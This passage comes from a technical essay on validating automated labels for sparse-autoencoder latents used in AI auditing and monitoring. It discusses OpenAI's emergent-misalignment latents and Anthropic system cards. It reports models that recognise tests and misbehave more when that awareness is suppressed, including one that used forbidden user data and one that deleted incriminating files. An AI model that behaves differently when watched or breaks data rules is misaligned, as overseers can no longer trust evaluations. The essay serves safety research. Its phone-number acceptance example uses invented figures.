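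Goodfire offers several reasons why Rakuten's case turned out differently. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests, the dictionary was small for the size of the model, the task was to classify single tokens, and many messages were in Japanese. On English data alone, and without the change to real messages, the latents had no advantage. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from one task. For now, an operator who has labelled examples should also train an ordinary probe and keep whichever does better on real traffic.

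Labels did help researchers find flaws in their datasets. Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found that a latent for punctuation could tell machine-written from human text, because the machine-written examples more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe over web text and reading where it responded most. A wrong label wastes only a few minutes here, because the researcher then checks the dataset directly.

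### Latents behind misaligned completions at OpenAI

Auditors often start from bad behaviour and look for its cause inside the model. OpenAI's main example is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported that a "misaligned persona" latent controlled this effect. The researchers found it by comparing latent activations before and after the harmful training, selecting the latents that changed most, and steering with each one.

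A latent's activation can change a lot without affecting the model's output, or change only a little and still matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore selected latents by their estimated effect. They took a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They estimated how much each latent's direction had contributed to the probability of each answer.

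The exact way would be to replace the direction's contribution with its average value, run the model again, and see how much less likely the answer became. Since the SAE had about two million latents, they used an approximation called *attribution*:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation vector on token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient $g_t$ is the rate at which the loss on the answer changes with the activation, where a higher loss means a less likely answer. Suppose the activation extends 3 units along $d_i$, compared with 1 on average. If the gradient along $d_i$ is −0.2 for the misaligned answer, the attribution is $0.2 \times (3 - 1) = 0.4$, so the direction made that answer more likely. If the gradient is 0.1 for the acceptable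 answer, the attribution is −0.2. The difference of 0.6 marks the latent as a possible cause of the misaligned answer.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over tokens and pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages. They tested each latent by steering, either suppressing it in the misaligned model or amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. More of these latents changed the behaviour than did 100 latents chosen by difference in activation, and their average effect was larger. They used the range of effects from random latents as a control.

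They repeated the experiment with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both experiments. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the strongest effect of any latent they tested in each case.

GPT-5 described the latent as long-form political argumentation about policy and ideological conflict when given the text that activates it most strongly, which is the usual basis for a label. It described the latent as provocative, aggressive and incendiary when given text that the model wrote under steering. The tokens the latent promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent, which fits its effect better than its input. An auditor who searched the dictionary for labels about misalignment would probably have passed over one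 about political argument.

This audit rests mainly on claim 4, which the researchers tested by steering instead of inferring it from a label. Claims 1 and 2 hardly matter, because the attribution formula uses only the decoder direction and ignores whether the latent fires. The researchers used the label to summarise a finding for readers. They don't explain why two such different behaviours share a latent, which they say needs further work. They also warn that the approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the actual and the average activation.

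A search guided by labels for bad behaviour would also miss latents that protect against it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. Several related to a helpful-assistant persona, and steering linked them to good behaviour. The SAE came from the base version of GPT-4o, so its labels might not hold in the fine-tuned model, but the steering tests didn't depend on the labels. Outside OpenAI, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports latents that became more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen models. Its SAEs are public, so others can check these latents.

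### SAE latents in Anthropic's system cards

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour in tests might not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, uses SAE latents to examine this problem.

Anthropic looked for latents that became more active during training on *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One of the latents that grew most was labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Another was an "AI safety" latent, according to Hua in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that such latents fired on a series of emails meant to trick the model into blackmail. The label contributed more here than in OpenAI's study, because Anthropic needed to know which of the growing latents were related to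 tests.

The researchers then suppressed these latents. They also suppressed directions they had built by taking the difference between the activations for two descriptions of a situation, such as a test and a real conversation. Suppression consistently made the model mention testing less often, but its effect on behaviour varied.

- On the honeypots, misaligned actions became more common, but never more so than for the older Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11%.
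- On 50 prompts that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, it normally mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved. With the latents suppressed, it misbehaved in a few percent of cases, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.
- On a test about financial crime, it did not misbehave in either condition.

In longer scenarios run by another model, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one case, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The strongest effects were much larger than those of suppressing random latents by the same amount, a control needed because any large change to the activations might damage the model's judgement. Anthropic still mentions impaired reasoning as a possible explanation for one case in which the model deleted incriminating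 files.

One weak point in the argument is its reliance on the label. A latent's direction might combine a representation of being tested with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case suppressing it would cause bad behaviour directly. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule this out, but considers it less likely because the text on which the latents fire doesn't seem to be about ethics. Such text can be a poor guide to a latent's effect, though, as it was for the "provocative" latent. The directions Anthropic built from pairs of descriptions support the argument better, since those descriptions don't mention good or bad conduct.

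Anthropic also tested whether the latents predict behaviour without steering. It used an earlier version of the model, which gave more varied responses, and sampled ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activations of four latents predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. A latent can therefore have a clear effect on behaviour when steered and still be a poor monitor.

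Anthropic accordingly concludes only that the model's internal recognition of tests influences some of its good behaviour, and says that it doesn't understand the mechanism. It also says that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, since signs of a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The experiments also don't support a finding that a model has no hidden awareness of tests. To report that, an auditor would need to establish claims 2 and 3 for every way in which the model might represent such awareness.

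In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described SAE latents as one of several practical tools Anthropic had experimented with. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that suppressing representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic leaves open whether the model is more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest, or whether asking if a situation is a test is part of how it recognises misuse, which it would then also do in real deployment.

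Anthropic used more ambitious labels for Claude Mythos Preview, which is described in its *System Card* (April 2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find causally important latents. The labels on these latents include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used similar methods for Claude Opus 4.7.

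Selecting latents by gradient gives evidence that they influence the output, but not that their labels are right. An auditor can check a label such as "security bypass" by comparing the latent's activity with what the model did. "Guilt and shame" is much harder to check, because the latent may fire on any text about wrongdoing, including a news report about someone else's crime. Its activity during a bad action would then show only that the model represented the topic. Testing the latent on such reports, and on bad actions described in neutral words, would help to show whether it tracks guilt and shame or only the topic of wrongdoing.

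## How far to rely on a label in practice

How much testing a label needs depends on its use. A wrong "guilt and shame" label matters little if an auditor uses it to choose which texts to read next, but a great deal if software blocks an answer whenever the latent fires.

### Four levels of reliance

No published standard sets out how far to trust a label. The four levels below are inferred from the experiments on how labels fail. The numbers refer to the six claims: precision (1), sensitivity (2), coverage (3), effect on behaviour (4), the score as a certificate (5) and a lasting link to one latent (6).

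| Use of the label | Claims needed | Tests required | Conclusions barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate latents | 1 and 6, loosely | Reading excerpts from all activation strengths | "The dictionary has no latent for this" |
| Sending cases to a human | 1, 2, 3 and 6, on deployment text | Fresh deployment examples, near-miss negatives, generated positives, neighbouring latents, comparison with a probe | "A message without an alarm is clean" |
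| Supporting a claim in an audit | 1 and 6; 2 and 3 for a finding of absence; 4 for a finding about causes | Fresh examples and near misses like the audit's own inputs, generated positives for a finding of absence, neighbouring latents, intervention for causes; repeated draws and both baselines if the audit cites a score | "The latent is silent, so the model lacks the concept"; any cause inferred from activations alone |
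| Triggering an automatic action | 1, 2, 3 and 6, within tight limits; 4 if the action changes the latent | All tests for sending cases to a human, with larger samples; intervention if the action steers the model; an independent check | "The measured error rates hold for new kinds of input" |

Claim 5 is missing because a high explanation score is not enough for any of the last three uses. The score can depend on which excerpts were sampled or how the test was laid out.

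In an audit, a label should also help someone find a mistake. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice when the model is wrong. For example, a doctor who reads that a model linked fatigue to iron deficiency may know that the link doesn't hold for this patient. The paper is a research agenda and reports no results, but an audit team could try the idea by giving reviewers cases with known errors, with labels for only half the cases.

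### What each test involves

Researchers designed most of these tests to compare SAEs or explainers. Using them to accept or reject one label is a further inference.

A label should be tested on text that was not used to write it. Delisle and Tan keep one set of articles for writing labels and another for testing them. The model that writes a label sees up to ten of the excerpts that activate the latent most strongly, and five from each quarter of its activations when ranked by strength. The test set has up to 50 activating excerpts from across the four quarters and 50 random ones on which the latent does not fire. It also has up to 50 harder excerpts on which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does. Two language models from different companies write labels and test each other's. An operator can copy this design but should take the excerpts from deployment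 traffic, because a label's precision depends on the mix of text.

Near-miss negatives are texts that closely resemble what the label describes but don't fit it. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses pairs of stories that describe one subject in contrasting ways and measures how much the latents' activations differ between them. The same idea works for a single label. For "personal phone numbers", a useful pair is "my mobile is" and "our helpline is", each followed by the same digits.

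When real examples that fit a label are scarce, generated ones can be used to test sensitivity, which is how often the latent activates on text that fits its label. Tian and colleagues generated their texts from excerpts that activate the latent, without using the label. Someone who wants to test the label should instead have a language model write texts from the label alone, because texts modelled on the excerpts may cover only part of what the label describes.

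When a latent misses a positive example, the operator should list the latents that did fire, because one of them may have absorbed that form of the concept. The operator should also use the discrimination test described earlier to check whether the label fits its own latent better than neighbouring ones.

Chen counts a language model's score for a label as evidence about the label only if it beats the score that the best rule ignoring the label gets on the same items. The score must also fall to that rule's level or below when the scorer receives another latent's label. Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random places. GPT-2's SAE requires a special marker at the start of each text, and Chen found that recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with the stored ones when the marker was included, but only 0.08 when it was missing. An operator who omits the marker is testing the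 label on activations that the SAE would never produce in normal use.

Only intervening on a latent can test claims about its effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations and outputs on natural text don't generally determine what an intervention will do, because the intervention can push the model in a direction that natural text never does. In one example, where Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the latent that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

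Gradients are a better guide to what removing a latent will do. Guo and colleagues used them to predict whether removal would raise or lower the probability of an answer, and were right in 91 to 97% of cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in 17 to 35%. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a latent that never fires there, which probably explains some of its failures. An auditor can use gradients to shortlist latents, then remove each one to measure its real effect.

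Measuring the effect of removing a latent requires controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) paired each latent it studied in two small Pythia models with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent fired. On separate text, removing the latent harmed predictions of its paired token more than other predictions for 45% of 405 latents. The figure was 0.5% for control latents with similar firing rates and strengths, so the pairing did provide information about the latents' effects.

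The paper also removed directions expected to matter for the token, to check whether the test could detect a real effect. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but in the larger one, removing them often had the wrong effect. A failed test in the larger model is therefore weak evidence that a latent does nothing. The result also depends on the intervention, since activating latents where they are normally inactive supported 65% of the matches.

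### The Stability Check and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *Stability Check* for researchers who compare SAEs by explanation score. The researcher repeats the scoring several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw of excerpts. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring latents from different runs overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The check measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

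The second threshold is lenient. With 250 latents, two top-ten lists that share just one latent pass, because their Jaccard index of 1/19 is about 2.5 times the chance value. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing both thresholds as a minimum condition for comparing scores, not as proof that the scores are valid.

A user with a single latent can't calculate an ICC, because it compares latents with one another. A reasonable substitute is to repeat the draw at least five times and report the full range of scores.

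Van der Ben and colleagues also provide a *Minimum Reporting Checklist* with five fields. It omits the scorer, which they held fixed throughout their experiments. The table adds the scorer and other details needed to rely on a label in practice.

| Field | What to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text | Checklist |
| Sampling | Number of activating excerpts and the method of choosing them | Checklist |
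| Draws | Number of independent draws; a single draw counts as a limitation | Checklist |
| Explainer | Model name and version | Checklist |
| Stability | ICC, top-list overlap or both | Checklist |
| Baselines | Score with a shuffled label and score of the best label-free rule | Chen |
| Scorer | Model name and version | Inference |
| Latent | Exact model and SAE, layer, latent number, label wording and activation threshold | Inference |
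| Deployment sample | Dates, languages and sources of the test messages | Inference |

### When someone searches many latents

A latent found by searching a whole dictionary needs stronger evidence than one chosen in advance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) gives the example of a researcher searching 32,000 latents for ones that track whether a text is positive or negative. Even if none did, a 5% significance threshold would produce about 1,600 false positives.

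There are two common ways to correct for this. *Family-wise* control limits the chance of even one false hit. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *False-discovery* control limits the expected share of false hits among all the hits. Its standard form is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *GEMCo* (2026) applies to counselling transcripts. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and keeps every result up to the largest rank $k$ for which

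$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false hits the researcher will accept. Suppose five latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.07 and 0.6, and $q$ is 0.1. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so the first four latents pass. A Bonferroni correction at the same level applies the limit of 0.02 to every latent and keeps only two.

According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works when the tests are independent or positively related, and a stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, works under any dependence. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active may not meet the first condition, because one latent can push another out, so the stricter version is safer for them. With 32,000 latents, its significance thresholds are about eleven times lower.

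*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which is about online product experiments, argues that false-discovery control suits fields where many effects are real. When most tested effects are null, a larger share of the extra results it lets through, compared with family-wise control, is false. A search for one safety concept among thousands of latents is such a case. False-discovery control still caps the expected share of false hits, which is enough for a list of candidates that someone will test again. An operator who wants to rely on a single latent without another test should use family-wise control.

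Enkhbayar uses a different method that allows for correlations between latents. It gives each latent an artificial twin, called a *knockoff*, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no further information about the answer. A classifier receives both, and the method keeps latents that the classifier weights much more heavily than their twins. To estimate the number of false hits, the method counts the twins that outweigh their latents by the same margin. In a search for sentiment in movie reviews, with a target of 10% false hits, the method kept 129 of 512 latents, so on average up to about 13 of them would be false.

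That guarantee assumes that the latents' activations are normally distributed, which is a poor description of values that are mostly zero. The search also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in a very small model. Choosing latents this way would exclude most of those for rare harms. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of latents examined are noise or spurious, but a latent could fail a strict test and still be connected with sentiment.

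No correction removes the bias from picking the best-looking latents, so *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends confirming the size of an effect on new data. For latents, this means choosing them on one set of messages and running the acceptance test on another.

### An acceptance test for "personal phone numbers"

Suppose a company's support service receives 100,000 messages a day, and about one in 1,000 contains a customer's personal phone number. The company wants to send the messages that contain a number to a person who removes it. A search of the labels found a latent labelled "personal phone numbers". The results below are invented, and another operator might choose different pass marks.

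The operator first defines a personal phone number as one that reaches a private individual, in any format. Company numbers don't count. The latent flags a message if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold on any token. The operator sets that threshold using older messages that won't appear in the test. To pass, the latent must miss fewer than 10% of personal numbers, and at least half of its flags must be correct. Each result must hold with 95% confidence.

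Two people then read 50 excerpts from across the latent's activation range before seeing the label. They agree that nearly all contain phone numbers, so the test can continue. If they had found no shared pattern, they would have rejected the latent.

**Positives.** Finding 60 real cases by reading random messages would take about 60,000 messages. The operator instead uses a text-matching rule and a language model to pick out 150 candidates, and the readers confirm 60 of them. The latent fires on all 60. The highest miss rate $m$ compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

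$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 4.9\%.$$

A latent that misses 5% of cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 60. With one miss, the limit would rise to 7.7%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take 299 positives without a miss. The limit is higher for subgroups because they contain fewer positives. Only 12 of the 60 messages are in French, so the limit on the miss rate for French messages is 22%.

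The other two methods found all 60 cases. To look for kinds they may have missed, the operator has a language model write 40 messages in varied formats from the label alone. The latent misses seven of these, all with the digits spelled out as words, and another latent, labelled "numbers written as words", fires on them. None of the 60 real cases had this form, perhaps because the methods that found them also miss it. The 4.9% limit therefore applies only to numbers written in digits.

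The readers check 90 near misses, which are messages that contain something similar to what the label describes. The latent fires on 24 of the 30 messages with company phone numbers, one of the 30 with order numbers and none of the 30 with dates, so an accurate label would be "phone numbers".

**Ordinary traffic.** Near misses show what causes false alarms but not how often they will occur, which requires a random sample of messages. If a share $p$ of messages are real cases, the latent's sensitivity is $s$, and a share $\pi$ of alarms must be correct, the false-alarm rate can be at most

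$$q_{\max} = \frac{ps}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If the sample contains no false alarms, the operator needs roughly $3/q_{\max}$ negatives to show at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most $q_{\max}$. The figures in the table are for a sensitivity of 95% and a requirement that half the alarms be correct.

| Share of messages that are real cases | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Negatives needed, with no false alarms |
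|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10.6% | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.96% | 311 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095% | about 3,150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095% | about 31,500 |

The 60 positives would be enough in every row, but the number of negatives grows as the harm gets rarer.

Even a good latent will probably produce a few false alarms, so the operator should plan to test more than the minimum number of negatives. Two false alarms in 3,200 negatives would give an estimated rate of 0.06%, but the upper limit would be 0.20%. At that rate, only about a third of alarms would be correct. Adding messages until the latent passes would invalidate the 95% figure, so the operator has to fix the sample size in advance. In this example, the sample is 25,600 negatives and the latent raises 16 false alarms. The upper limit is just under 0.095%, so the latent narrowly passes.

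This large sample takes little reading because the software runs the latent on every message and a person reads only the 42 or so that it flags. About 26 of those flags are correct.

Thirteen of the 16 false alarms are company phone numbers, as the near misses suggested. If the service took on a client whose customers often quote such numbers, and they came to appear in 1% of all messages, they would cause false alarms on 0.8% of messages. Precision would fall from about 62% to 11%.

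The operator also runs a detection test on 100 excerpts, half of them activating. A language model scores 0.93 with the label "personal phone numbers", 0.95 with "phone numbers" and 0.51 with a label from another latent. The best label-free rule scores 0.53, so the model is clearly using the label. But the score for the original label ranges from 0.89 to 0.96 over five draws, so the test can't show which of the two phone-number labels is right, as the near misses did with 30 messages.

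The operator renames the latent "phone numbers" and approves it for routing English messages to a person. French messages and numbers written as words need another method. The latent isn't suitable for deleting numbers automatically, because that would also delete company numbers that customers need. Nobody tested the latent's effect on the model, because routing messages doesn't depend on claim 4.

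### Keeping a label in use

Before deployment, the operator should compare the latent with a probe trained on separate labelled messages and with the simple text-matching rule. If either does as well as the latent on fresh traffic, the operator has little reason to depend on an SAE. This recommendation and the others for daily operation are inferences, except where a source is named.

Where there is little evidence, the system should abstain and pass the message to another method instead of treating an inactive latent as a negative result. In the example, this applies to French and spelled-out numbers, and it would also apply to messages much longer than those in the test.

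Each stored alarm needs the identifiers from the reporting table. If the model changes, the whole acceptance test needs to be run again with some recent messages added. A new SAE may have no matching latent to test. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, after a billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable between training runs with 64 active latents per token, and 56% were stable with 128.

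The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the full-data result with far fewer tokens. But for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents were strictly matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. They call for explicit reproducibility checks to support any claim about individual latents.

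Between updates, a change in the firing rate can indicate a change in traffic. The example latent should raise about 160 alarms a day, and chance alone would rarely move that number outside 120 to 200. Traffic also varies by weekday and season, so the operator should set the range from past counts. A steady rate is only weak reassurance, because new false alarms can offset missed cases in the count, so someone should also read a sample of alarms every week.

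Reading a random sample of the messages on which the latent didn't fire is a poor way to look for misses. If one message in 1,000 is a real case and the latent misses 5% of those, only about one in 20,000 of the messages it didn't fire on is a miss. A better independent check is to run a different kind of detector on the same traffic and have a person read the messages on which the two disagree. This still won't find cases that both miss.

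Human judgement also matters earlier in the process. Kim and colleagues note that a labelling model may write misleading labels, so nobody should rely on the explainer and scorer alone.

### Whether testing removes the saving

This much testing could cancel the savings that made automatic labelling attractive. The acceptance test above needs about 370 human judgements per label from each reader. Experts in the study by Kim and colleagues took between half a minute and just over a minute per judgement, and received \$70 an hour. At a minute per judgement, one reader would need a little over six hours to test a label, at a cost of about \$430. Testing every latent in a dictionary of 16,384 would cost about \$7 million per reader.

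Automated labels reduce 16,384 candidate latents to a handful, and people need to test only the ones they plan to rely on. Testing five would cost about \$2,150 per reader, and most other labels would need only a quick look at their excerpts. Automated labels therefore still save money in search and in the early stages of an audit.

The objection is stronger for monitors. An operator who has collected 60 confirmed positives and thousands of negatives already has much of the data needed to train a probe, which may well work better than the latent. In that case, the label has helped with finding the concept and understanding the errors, but it hasn't saved the work of collecting examples.

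In the cases Marks has in mind, nobody can collect such examples, so nobody can run the acceptance test. An auditor can still use the label to choose what to investigate and can test the latent's effect by intervening on it, but should not let the label trigger an automatic action.
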